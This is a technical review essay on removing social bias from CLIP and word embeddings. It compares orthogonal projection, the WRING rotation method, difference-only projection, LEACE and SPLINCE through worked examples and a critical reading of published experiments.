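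Such overlaps can occur by chance. Two random vectors of 512 numbers, the size of the embeddings in a common version of CLIP, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. A small bias is therefore not guaranteed to be amplified even when the vectors are nearly perpendicular, because the altering term can be larger than the amplification and can have either sign. This agrees with a later remark by Gerych and colleagues that "projection doesn't always increase bias, but it's unpredictable".

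### Effects on search rankings

The amplification factor has no effect on the order of search results if a system edits only the query. For an image embedding x of length 1, the new score is

cos(v′, x) = (v · x − P_C v · x) / ‖v′‖.

Projection changes the order of the images only by removing from each score the part that came from the target concept, P_C v · x. The denominator is the same for every image, so dividing by it doesn't affect the order.

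This loss can still increase bias in the results. Suppose a collection contains four photographs, one for each combination of background and breed. Each embedding has 0.6 in its background coordinate, 0.48 in its breed coordinate and 0.64 for everything else.

| Photograph | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador indoors | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pit bull indoors | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Labrador outdoors | 0.64 | 0.80 |
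| Pit bull outdoors | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Before projection, the top two results are the indoor photographs, one of each breed, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5 for background and 0 for breed. After projection, background no longer affects the scores, so breed determines the order. The top two results are now the labradors, and the gap is 0 for background and 0.5 for breed. Without the division by 0.8, the scores would be 0.64 for labradors and 0.41 for pit bulls, which gives the same ranking.

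The parity gap can also fall when the cosine bias does not change. Suppose a query is biased toward indoor scenes but has no breed bias, and most of the indoor photographs show labradors while the whole collection is evenly split between breeds. The query at first returns mostly labradors because of its indoor bias. Projecting out the background concept removes that bias and can bring the results closer to an even split.

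Gerych and colleagues derive their formula for cosine bias but measure bias in search results by the demographic parity gap. With fixed image embeddings, the amplification factor cannot itself increase that gap, so the increases must come from removing the target component of the scores. They do not draw this distinction, so their theory and experiments support each other less directly than they seem to.

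The ranking argument no longer holds if the system also projects and rescales the images, because each image's score is then multiplied by its own factor. The factor is 1.25 for an image with a removed share of 0.36, but only 1.03 for one with a removed share of 0.05. Images that express the target concept strongly would therefore tend to rise in the ranking.

### Effects on labels, probabilities and thresholds

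Zero-shot classification instead compares a single image with several edited prompts, each with its own rescaling factor. Suppose an image has no component in the removed subspace and scores 0.30 for "labrador" and 0.32 for "pit bull". If the removed share is 0.36 for the labrador prompt and 0.05 for the pit bull prompt, the scores become 0.375 and 0.328 after rescaling. The predicted label changes even though the image and its inner products with the prompts stay the same. When scores are positive, as CLIP's usually are, rescaling favours the labels most strongly associated with the removed concept.

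Chuang and colleagues applied projection to class prompts in this way and found that it did not improve performance in some tests. They attribute this to imprecise concept directions, but unequal amplification factors could also contribute. Keeping the shortened prompt vectors at their new lengths avoids the unequal amplification, so the scores in the example would stay at 0.30 and 0.32.

Even a factor shared by all the labels changes the model's confidence. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so two labels whose similarities differ by 0.02 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. If both prompts have a removed share of 0.36 and the image has no target component, the difference grows to 0.025 and the probabilities become 92% and 8%.

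A shared factor also matters when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, criticised a filter that kept only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. For one photograph, a misogynistic caption scored 0.31 and another caption scored 0.28. Projecting a concept out of the second caption would have raised its score to 0.30 if the removed share was 13% and the image had no component in the removed subspace.

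Some bias measures, by contrast, do not change when every association is multiplied by the same factor. The word-association test WEAT, for example, divides the difference in association between two sets of words by the standard deviation of their associations. Multiplying every association by 1.25 multiplies both numbers by 1.25, so the score stays the same. A rise in the WEAT score after projection must therefore have another cause, such as unequal factors or overlap between concepts.

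*Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that projecting a gender direction out of GloVe word vectors raised the WEAT score for gendered words and pleasant or unpleasant words from 0.610 to 0.825. With longer word lists, however, the score for the same pair of concepts fell from 0.334 to 0.082, so the increase may be due more to the choice of words than to projection.

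### Are different concepts nearly perpendicular?

Gerych and colleagues expect concept subspaces to be perpendicular in many cases because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces nearly are. When they measured the similarity between directions from different concepts, the largest average was 0.026 for gender and race, and 0.024 for dog breed and background. For the season, colour and gender of clothing, it was 0.231, so perpendicularity is a poor approximation there. Some directions can also overlap more than the average. For dog breed and background, the standard deviation was 0.039, which is larger than the average.

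Embeddings are more similar to one another than random vectors are. Besides the average of 0.51 for captions, Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between photographs in CLIP's image encoder. None of the caption pairs or photograph pairs they compared had a negative similarity. Training alone does not explain the pattern, since embeddings from an untrained image network had an average similarity of 0.99. Raw group directions from different concepts can therefore be far from perpendicular just because they share a common component.

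However, a common component does not always produce an altering term. It cancels out if d₁ and d₂ contain it equally, as it did when both dog breeds leaned indoors. It matters more whether the difference between the two groups, d₁ − d₂, is perpendicular to what projection removes.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tests whether demographic directions in CLIP's text encoder are perpendicular. The researchers embedded prompts for ten professions with and without words such as "male", "female", "black" and "asian", and averaged the differences. The vectors for "male" and "female" were positively correlated, as were those for different races. The researchers conclude that the concepts are entangled, and suggest that the two gender vectors share a component for "human subject". That component would largely cancel in the difference between the two vectors, so the correlations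 are weak evidence of whether removing gender would alter racial bias.

They also found that adding a race vector to a gender vector approximated the vector for the combination well, with cosine similarities above 0.87. But vectors can be added this way whether or not they are perpendicular.

A theoretical result gives some reason to expect perpendicular differences. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies linear classifiers that learn from some combinations of concepts and must recognise the rest. It proves that, for concepts with two values, the classifiers can do this reliably only if the direction that changes one concept is perpendicular to the direction that changes another. "Reliably" includes making the same predictions whichever suitable set of combinations they were trained on, a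 condition real models meet only approximately.

In pretrained image models, the average similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. The models were tested on datasets that systematically combine attributes such as shape, colour, size and position. Training seems to make these directions more nearly perpendicular, but their similarity is still more than twice that of random vectors of 512 numbers. The datasets also lack the associations that make social concepts difficult to separate, such as the one between gender and occupation.

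Zhao and colleagues selected the 100 of CLIP's 512 embedding coordinates that were most useful for predicting gender from face photographs, and did the same for race and age. Gender and race had 37 coordinates in common, gender and age had 31, and race and age had 20. Chance would give about 20 for each pair. The concepts are therefore not stored in separate coordinates, but their directions could still be perpendicular. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though they use the same two coordinates.

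Their projection experiments are more informative. Removing ten gender directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 95% to 59% but left its accuracy on race and age almost unchanged. Removing ten age directions reduced accuracy on race from 71% to 31% and on gender from 95% to 55%. The effect on other concepts thus depends on which concept's directions are removed. The unchanged accuracies are weaker evidence than the large falls, because a classifier that loses one useful direction can often rely on others.

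Some social concepts clearly overlap in word vectors. *VERB* (2021), a tool for visualising debiasing methods, shows a visible correlation between gender and occupation directions, with "maid" towards the female end and "engineer" towards the male end. Aboagye and colleagues computed inner products between three concept directions in GloVe vectors. The values were 0.06 for gender and nationality (represented by common names from the United States and Mexico), 0.07 for gender and pleasantness, and 0.17 for nationality and pleasantness. These values depend on the lengths of the directions as well as the angles between them, but the three associations rank in the same order under WEAT.

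One would expect this kind of overlap where training data link two concepts. A gender stereotype about an occupation is an association between occupation and gender, which the model learns as a similarity between vectors. For related social concepts, the altering term may therefore matter more than the amplification factor. Anyone who edits an embedding can calculate the amplification factor from the embedding and the removed subspace alone. Calculating the altering term also requires the other concept's group directions, which are unavailable if nobody has identified that concept.

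## Rotation instead of removal, tested on image search

Projection amplifies other biases because it shortens the embedding. Gerych and colleagues therefore propose adding back a vector that is as long as the removed component but favours no group. They call the method Weighted Rotational DebiasING, or WRING. Like projection, it edits the embeddings of a trained model without retraining it. In their image searches, it changed untargeted biases much less than projection did. However, the projection they compared it with probably also removed what the groups have in common. Keeping that shared component might have avoided most of the side effects without rotation.

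### How WRING works

WRING replaces an embedding v with

v′ = v − P_C v + ‖P_C v‖ w,

where w is a vector of length 1 in the concept subspace that is equally similar to every group direction. The new component is as long as the one it replaces, so v′ has the same length as v. It also lies inside the concept subspace, so inner products with directions perpendicular to that subspace stay the same. The cosine similarity to any perpendicular concept therefore doesn't change at all.

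To find w, let the columns of A be the group directions, each rescaled to length 1. Since w must have the same inner product with every column, Aᵀw must be a multiple of **1**, a column of ones. Since w lies in the concept subspace, it also equals Aα for some list of weights α. Combining the two conditions makes AᵀAα a multiple of **1**. AᵀA has an inverse as long as no group direction is a combination of the others, so we can choose α = (AᵀA)⁻¹**1**. This gives

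w̃ = A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1** and w = w̃ / ‖w̃‖.

In the earlier example, the query "a photo of a loyal dog" had the embedding v = (0.6, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.64), with coordinates for indoors, outdoors, labrador, pit bull and everything else. The columns of A are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so AᵀA is the identity matrix, w̃ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and w is about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, 0). The removed component has length 0.6, and replacing it with a vector of the same length along w makes v′ about (0.42, 0.42, 0.48, 0, 0.64). The background bias falls from 0.6 to 0, and the labrador bias stays at 0.48, whereas projection raised it to 0.60.

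A query that leaned towards outdoor scenes by the same amount would end up at the same point. WRING thus removes information about which group a query leans towards and keeps only how strongly the query relates to the concept. This can create new associations, as in the example, where the query's similarity to outdoor scenes rose from 0 to 0.42 after the edit.

If the two concepts overlap, WRING can change other biases too. For an embedding and breed directions of length 1, the breed bias changes by

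(‖P_C v‖ w − P_C v) · (d₁ − d₂).

The next table shows the results of applying both edits to the same query. The first five rows use the breed directions from the previous section, and the last uses a labrador direction that leans toward the outdoor direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0).

| Which breed directions lean | Labrador bias before | After projection | After WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
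| Labradors indoors | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Pit bulls indoors | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Pit bulls strongly indoors | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Both indoors | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Labradors outdoors | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

WRING changes the bias less than projection in the first five cases but more in the last. In the last case, it gives the query an outdoor component, which labradors share. Gerych and colleagues call the contribution of this new component a "dampening" term because they expect it to offset the altering term, but here it adds to the bias. In their test on synthetic vectors, projection always increased the other bias more than WRING did. That test varied only one angle between the concepts, so it doesn't rule out cases like this one.

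### Removing only the differences between groups

Removing only the differences between the group directions, such as c₁ − c₂, already makes an embedding equally similar to all groups. With m groups, the concept subspace has m dimensions and the differences span m − 1 of them. The remaining dimension is the line along w, because w has the same inner product with every group direction and is therefore perpendicular to every difference. If the group directions have length 1, removing only the differences leaves

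v − P_C v + (v · w) w.

Full projection, difference-only projection and WRING therefore differ only in the multiple of w they keep. The results for the loyal-dog query follow.

| Edit | Multiple of w | Length of result | Labrador bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Difference-only projection | v · w = 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| WRING | ‖P_C v‖ = 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Here difference-only projection falls about halfway between the other two, because the indoor and outdoor directions are perpendicular. Group directions in CLIP are often much closer together. In the previous section's Waterbirds example, based on similarities from Chuang and colleagues, v · w is 0.743 and ‖P_C v‖ is 0.757, so WRING would lower the amplification factor only from 1.01, under difference-only projection, to 1. WRING's advantage is large only when the difference in a query's similarity to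 the groups is large compared with the similarity it shares with all of them.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* for removing only the differences between prompt embeddings. The prompts "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both contain the meaning of "doctor", so projecting out the whole span of their embeddings removes the profession along with the gender.

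They compared their method with the full projection of Chuang and colleagues on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Before debiasing, the correct photograph was among the top five results for 91.0% of captions. This fell to 84.4% after full projection and to 90.4% after their method. A score for how much the top 1,000 results over-represent one gender fell from 20.3 to 14.1 after full projection and to 11.8 after their method.

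However, unlike full projection, their method also edits the image embeddings, averages several phrasings of each group prompt and deliberately keeps a small part of the differences. When Lian and colleagues edited only the text, the gender score was 13.3, much closer to that of full projection. They do not report search accuracy for this version, and they did not test whether bias increased on a concept they had not targeted.

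After projecting, Zhao and colleagues also add an average's component in the concept subspace to every embedding. The average is taken over the embeddings of images whose group a classifier cannot identify confidently. This raised accuracy in recognising occupations by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points in three models and hardly changed the disparity between groups. *When Language Overwrites Vision* similarly subtracts the average text embedding from an image embedding before calculating the part to remove, so the average's component stays in the result.

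Keeping the length constant is not enough to prevent amplification. *IsoAct* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also edits CLIP embeddings by rotation. It moves the component along a concept direction towards a neutral value and rescales everything else to keep the length at 1. If the neutral value is 0 and the edit is at full strength, this is the same as projection followed by rescaling, and the loyal-dog query's labrador bias rises to 0.60. WRING avoids this by restoring the length inside the concept subspace.

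### Did the baseline remove what the groups share?

We can't judge how much rotation itself contributed to the published results without knowing which group directions the projection baseline used. Gerych and colleagues describe the image-derived directions in two ways. In the main text, each direction comes from the 100 images most similar to the query, while in the appendix it is the average embedding of all the group's images in a reference set. They don't mention subtracting the average of all images from each group's average (centring), although they do subtract neutral prompts for text-derived directions.

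The usual form of centring would also make the WRING formula unusable. Once we subtract the overall average, the group averages, weighted by group size, add up to zero. Each is then a linear combination of the others, so AᵀA has no inverse. With two groups, the centred averages point in opposite directions, and only the zero vector on their line is equally similar to both. So the researchers almost certainly did not centre the averages this way.

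The uncentred average embeddings of different groups of photographs are likely to be almost parallel. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) notes, as earlier studies did, that CLIP's image embeddings lie in one cone and its text embeddings in another. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between photographs. Suppose that this figure holds for photographs of a man and a woman, and that photographs of two people of the same gender have an average similarity of 0.50. For large groups, the averages for men and women then have a cosine similarity of 0.47/0.50 = 0.94.

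If a text query has a similarity of 0.30 to the men's average and 0.28 to the women's, full projection removes 9.0% of its squared length. Of this, 8.7 percentage points come from the component the two averages share and only 0.3 from the difference between the groups.

Losing the shared component can reorder the search results, because it lowers each photograph's score by 0.29 times the photograph's similarity to w. A photograph with a similarity of 0.75 would lose 0.029 more than one with a similarity of 0.65, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the query's similarities to the men's and women's averages. Projection would push down the photographs most typical of the collection, whatever the person's gender. If those photographs show one race more often than the rest of the collection does, the racial balance of the results would change too.

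Difference-only projection would preserve the first photograph's advantage of 0.029, and WRING would make it 0.030. The two methods would therefore rank the photographs almost identically, and nearly all of WRING's improvement over full projection would come from keeping the shared component. Gerych and colleagues did not test difference-only projection on image-derived directions, so we cannot tell from their results how far this holds for their data.

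WRING also cannot prevent every side effect in search. In the previous section's example, all four photographs have the same similarity to w, so WRING adds the same amount to each score. The ranking is therefore the same as after projection, and the demographic parity gap for breed still rises to 0.5, even though WRING leaves the query's cosine bias for breed unchanged.

### The search experiments

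Gerych and colleagues used four datasets. FairFace and CelebA contain photographs of people, and the concepts were gender and race. Spawrious contains images of dogs of several breeds against different backgrounds. The fourth contains photographs of fashion products, and the concepts were season, colour and gender. They tested three versions of CLIP: ViT-B/32, the larger ViT-L/14, and a ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION-2B dataset.

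The queries for people were 111 words, of which 11 were about appearance ("attractive"), 77 about behaviour ("bossy") and 23 about portrayal in the media ("exotic"). The queries for dogs were nine phrases, such as "protecting a child" and "wagging tail". Each experiment removed one concept and measured the parity gap for that concept and one other.

They repeated each experiment 100 times. For each run, they drew a new sample from the dataset with replacement and set aside 20% of it to calculate the image-derived directions. An image drawn twice could end up in both parts. This overlap probably matters little for averages over whole groups, but it would matter more for directions based on 100 images.

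The comparison also included Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), which finds the coordinates that best predict a person's group and replaces them with average values from images that a classifier cannot confidently assign to a group.

The table shows the average gap for the target concept and the average percentage change in the gap for the untargeted one. A positive change means the untargeted bias increased.

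| Method | ViT-L/14: target gap | ViT-L/14: untargeted change | ViT-B/32: target gap | ViT-B/32: untargeted change | LAION: target gap | LAION: untargeted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.167 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Projection, image-derived | 0.048 | +26.7 ± 17.4 | 0.047 | +20.8 ± 20.5 | 0.040 | +5.3 ± 16.4 |
| WRING, image-derived | 0.048 | +0.4 ± 4.3 | 0.045 | −1.5 ± 3.4 | 0.044 | +1.6 ± 2.4 |
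| Projection, text-derived | 0.150 | −0.6 ± 2.5 | 0.161 | −0.3 ± 3.9 | 0.162 | +0.6 ± 1.7 |
| WRING, text-derived | 0.152 | −0.8 ± 3.1 | 0.158 | +1.0 ± 5.5 | 0.153 | +0.3 ± 2.6 |
| SFID | 0.146 | +4.8 ± 9.0 | 0.152 | +1.4 ± 9.1 | 0.131 | −0.4 ± 5.1 |

With image-derived directions, projection and WRING both reduced the target gap by about two thirds or more. Projection also increased the untargeted gap on average in all three models, while WRING left it almost unchanged. The evidence for amplification is weakest in the LAION-trained model, where the spread is three times the average increase.

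With text-derived directions, neither method changed the untargeted gap much, but neither consistently reduced the target gap, which fell by about 10% in one model and rose in the other two. The edits may have lacked side effects because they had little effect on the search results at all. The same may be true of SFID. After Zhao and colleagues used it to remove gender from FairFace embeddings, a linear classifier could still predict gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before.

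### Signed and unsigned changes

The main figures in the WRING paper show only the size of each change, not its direction. A gap of 0.10 that falls to 0.05 and one that rises to 0.15 both count as a 50% change. An edit with no systematic effect would still score above zero, because random increases and decreases cannot cancel out. These figures alone therefore cannot establish that an edit amplifies bias.

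The paper also breaks the results down by query type, which lets us estimate how much this matters. These tables appear to give the size of each change in percentage points. Dividing each change by the original gap for the untargeted concept gives an average change after projection, ignoring sign, of about 32% for ViT-L/14, 36% for ViT-B/32 and 24% for the LAION-trained model. The signed averages were 26.7%, 20.8% and 5.3%. If both sets of tables cover the same cases, most of the change in ViT-L/14 was an increase, while increases and decreases largely cancelled out in the LAION-trained model.

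A signed change can still fail to show that a bias has reversed direction. If search results first over-represent men by ten percentage points and later over-represent women by ten, the parity gap is 0.10 both times, so the change is zero.

WRING changed the untargeted gap less than image-derived projection did in 51 of the 54 comparisons in the detailed tables. In the other three, the methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. But WRING's effect was not always close to zero. When the researchers removed background from searches for dangerous dogs with ViT-L/14, the breed gap changed by 4.8 points with WRING and 8.0 with projection.

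These tables don't include the fashion dataset, where concepts overlap most and WRING's guarantee does not apply. Gerych and colleagues show one set of fashion search results, in which the top ten "expensive" items have less colour bias after WRING.

The largest changes came from removing race in CelebA. For behaviour queries with ViT-B/32, projection changed the gender gap by 21.0 points from its original 16.6. A gap can't fall below zero, so it must have risen to about 38 points. WRING changed the gap by only 0.3 points. Removing race from CelebA accounts for a sixth of the comparisons but 33% to 39% of the total percentage change after projection, depending on the model.

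CelebA has no race labels, so the researchers used CLIP's zero-shot classification to label people as white or black. If CLIP applied one of these labels more often to men than to women, the race directions would also contain information about gender. Removing them could then change the gender balance partly because of labelling errors. In FairFace, which has its own race labels, removing race changed the gender gap by only 0.6 to 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 to 21.0 in CelebA. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the labels may not be the reason.

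### Effects on accuracy

Gerych and colleagues also removed gender from a classifier that predicts hair colour in CelebA, then compared its accuracy across groups defined by gender and by three untargeted attributes. The test included FairerCLIP, which trains an additional mapping to make embeddings less statistically dependent on an attribute. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, gender | Accuracy gap, gender | Accuracy gap, age | Accuracy gap, skin tone | Accuracy gap, nose shape |
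|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.8 | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

FairerCLIP achieved the highest worst-group accuracy for gender but widened the other gaps the most. WRING improved on projection for gender, age and nose shape. But it widened the skin tone gap from 5.3 to 8.9 points, while projection widened it only to 6.4. Across the three untargeted attributes, the gap grew by an average of 2.1 points with WRING and 2.3 with projection, so WRING had almost no advantage in this test.

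The researchers emphasise that worst-group accuracy for the untargeted attributes stayed very close to the original. With WRING, it fell by less than two points in each case. The table includes no measure of spread, so the skin-tone result could be due to chance.

They also measured how accurately searches retrieved tops and bottoms from the fashion dataset. They concluded that WRING consistently maintains accuracy, but some of their figures contradict this. When they removed season from ViT-B/32 using text-derived directions, accuracy for tops fell from 44% to 14% with WRING, but only to 43% with projection. When they removed colour from the LAION-trained model using image-derived directions, it fell from 81% to 63% with WRING and to 77% with projection.

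### WRING inside another debiasing method

Gerych and colleagues suggest replacing projection with WRING in existing debiasing methods. They tested this with the method from *BendVLM*, which calculates new group directions for every query. For "a photo of a nurse", a language model writes versions that mention a male and a female nurse. The method subtracts the original query's embedding from theirs, adds some general gender prompts, and projects out the resulting directions. It then selects the reference photographs of men and women that best match the query, and adjusts the query's embedding to be equally similar, on average, to both groups. This second step is necessary because equal similarity to the text prompts doesn't guarantee equal similarity to the photographs.

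On FairFace, WRING changed untargeted bias considerably less than projection did, while still reducing bias on the target concept. But these results again show only the size of the changes.

The shared component may also explain part of this improvement. The WRING paper takes its text-derived directions for this test from phrases such as "a male nurse" and does not mention subtracting the original query. Without that subtraction, the directions would contain most of the query's meaning. Suppose "a nurse" has a similarity of 0.95 to both "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and those two phrases have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Full projection would remove 95% of the query's squared length, although the query favours neither gender. Difference-only projection and WRING would both leave it unchanged.

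### Tests on newer models

The three models in the WRING experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and no independent group appears to have published a replication on newer image-text encoders. Gerych told MIT EECS that extending the method to generative language models is "the reasonable next step".

Park and colleagues describe WRING as closely related to their own method but leave it out of their main experiments. They tested ViT-B/32 and MERU, an image-text model that places embeddings in hyperbolic space. After removing age, gender or race from FairFace embeddings, they measured how well a linear classifier could still predict that attribute. They scored the results from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the level reached with shuffled labels).

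On CLIP, Park and colleagues' method scored 0.92 for age, 0.43 for gender and 0.80 for race. The method of Zhao and colleagues, which does not preserve length, scored 0.75, 0.82 and 0.97. Both methods kept at least 98.7% of CLIP's original accuracy in image search, so preserving length made little difference there. On MERU, Park and colleagues' method scored higher for all three attributes, from 0.89 to 0.98. Each test measured only the attribute the researchers had removed, so the results do not show whether bias on the other attributes increased.

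## Edits designed to disturb other concepts less

WRING leaves cosine bias unchanged for every concept perpendicular to the target, including unnamed ones. LEACE makes the smallest average change that removes a concept, and SPLINCE also preserves the embeddings' relation to one chosen label. OSCaR and iterative subspace rectification keep two named concepts but make their directions perpendicular. Subspace Projection Debiasing replaces the removed component with a neutral one. None of these methods guarantees anything about an unnamed concept that overlaps the directions it edits.

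### How LEACE works

*LEACE* proves that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when every feature (each number in the vector) has zero covariance with the target concept z. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Let Σ_xz be the vector of covariances between the features and z. For a concept with two groups, Σ_xz points along the difference between the group averages. Multiplying embeddings by a matrix P makes them linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_xz = 0.

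Many matrices satisfy this condition. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared distance between old and new embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ} W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding, and W is a "whitening" matrix that gives all features a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. P_{WΣ} projects onto the direction of WΣ_xz, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. If z is a single number and the features' covariance matrix Σ_xx has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

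r(x) = x − t(x) Σ_xz, where t(x) = Σ_xzᵀ Σ_xx⁻¹ (x − μ) / (Σ_xzᵀ Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xz).

The numerator of t(x) is the best linear prediction of z from the embedding, minus z's average. LEACE therefore moves an embedding further when its predicted z is further from that average. Mean projection, the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, moves embeddings along the same line but uses the inner product of x with Σ_xz to set the distance.

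For example, suppose each embedding is (a, a + z), where a and z are independently 1 or −1 and z is the concept to erase. Mean projection deletes the second feature, which leaves (a, 0) and makes a mean squared change of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the second feature unrelated to z, which gives (a, a) and a mean squared change of 1. The two methods give the same result if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to show that a common way of erasing concepts from generative models is a special case of LEACE.

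The simplified formula also shows which other concepts LEACE leaves alone. For any direction d, the inner product changes from d · x to

d · r(x) = d · x − t(x)(d · Σ_xz),

and d · Σ_xz is the covariance between the score d · x and z. If a score is uncorrelated with the target in the data used to fit the edit, it stays the same for every embedding, whether or not anyone has named it. Mean projection has the same property.

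This protects inner products but not cosine similarities, because LEACE also changes the embedding's length. Unlike orthogonal projection, it can make an embedding longer, which reduces cosine bias on uncorrelated concepts instead of amplifying it. In some early experiments, LEACE made embeddings inside a language model so long that the computation failed. The fix was to mix in an orthogonal projection when the average squared length would otherwise have grown.

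"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" tests for side effects by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models. In the smallest LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting part of speech. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE had the lower loss in all seven models, and the paper attributes this to less damage to other features. The test does not show which features were damaged or whether any social bias changed.

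### Two correlated features

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, and each person's embedding has two features. The first, x₁, is 1 for women and −1 for men. The second, x₂, measures how strongly the person is associated with nursing and has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ with x₁. The target concept is gender, so z = x₁. The nursing feature therefore averages ρ for women and −ρ for men.

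Projecting out the first coordinate gives (0, x₂). The nursing feature is still correlated with gender, so a linear classifier can use it to predict gender better than chance. For LEACE, Σ_xz = (1, ρ) and t(x) = x₁, so the result is

r(x) = (0, x₂ − ρx₁).

LEACE removes the remaining gender information by altering the nursing feature. The table shows the results for ρ = 0.6.

| Edit | New embedding | New nursing feature's correlation with gender | Its correlation with the old nursing feature | Mean squared change |
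|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out x₁ | (0, x₂) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mean projection | (0.26x₁ − 0.44x₂, 0.74x₂ − 0.44x₁) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.36 |

No edit can both achieve linear guardedness and leave the nursing feature unchanged, because guardedness requires every feature to have zero covariance with gender, and the original nursing feature has covariance ρ. The same is true of any feature correlated with the target.

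Removing the difference between the group averages also creates differences between individuals. A woman and a man who both start with x₂ = 1 end up with 0.4 and 1.6, respectively. This is an example of the leakage within task groups that He and colleagues proved unavoidable in such cases.

Whether the change to x₂ counts as damage depends on why the correlation exists. If the nursing feature is higher for women only because of a stereotype in the training text, the user may want that difference removed. If x₂ measured pregnancy, removing the difference would erase a valid association. The covariances are the same in both cases, so LEACE makes the same edit.

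### Why the smallest average change can still be large

LEACE minimises the mean squared change to both the whole embedding and every score d · x. In the example, x₂ − ρx₁ is the closest possible replacement for x₂ that is uncorrelated with gender. The change can still be large, since the nursing feature loses ρ² of its variance, which is 36% for ρ = 0.6 and 81% for ρ = 0.9.

In a large embedding, a small average change does not guarantee a small change to any particular concept. Suppose we add 510 features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, uncorrelated with the first two features and with one another. The mean squared length is then 512. With ρ = 0.9, LEACE's mean squared change is 1.81, or about 0.35% of the total, yet the nursing feature still loses 81% of its variance.

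In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) measured a loss of this kind in real embeddings. They selected biographies so that 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not, then removed gender from the biographies' BERT embeddings. The squared length of the covariance between the embeddings and the "professor" label fell to 7% of its original value with LEACE and to 0.1% with mean projection.

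LEACE may have to remove everything if the concept to be erased has many components. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case where the concept is a vector and its covariance matrix with the embedding is invertible. The zero matrix is then the only one that satisfies the guardedness condition, so LEACE maps every embedding to the zero vector. It does so even though some of the covariances are small, because guardedness requires every covariance to be exactly zero after erasure.

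### Protecting one named label

Holstege and colleagues propose SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), which adds a second condition to LEACE. Let Σ_xy be the covariances between the features and a label y that the user wants to protect, such as occupation. SPLINCE finds the matrix with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

The second condition preserves both the direction and the length of Σ_xy. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the length would be a weaker requirement. A solution exists only if the two covariance vectors point along different lines.

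In the example with ρ = 0.6, let the protected label be the nursing feature itself. SPLINCE gives

r(x) = (0.6, 1) · (x₂ − 0.6x₁) / 0.64.

After SPLINCE, the covariance between the new and old nursing features is 1, the same as before the edit, compared with 0.64 after LEACE. But their correlation is still 0.8, because SPLINCE enlarged what remained of the feature and did not restore the lost part.

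The enlargement affects other concepts too. SPLINCE also moves each embedding along Σ_xz, so scores uncorrelated with the target stay the same. But for any unnamed feature correlated with gender, the mean squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as with LEACE. The factor is 1.56 for ρ = 0.6 and 5.3 for ρ = 0.9. This result follows from the formulas but is not in the paper. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the label can distort the embeddings.

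They also prove that the choice between LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection makes no difference if one retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because all three edits discard the same direction and the new classifier can compensate for any rescaling of the rest. The choice matters when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularisation.

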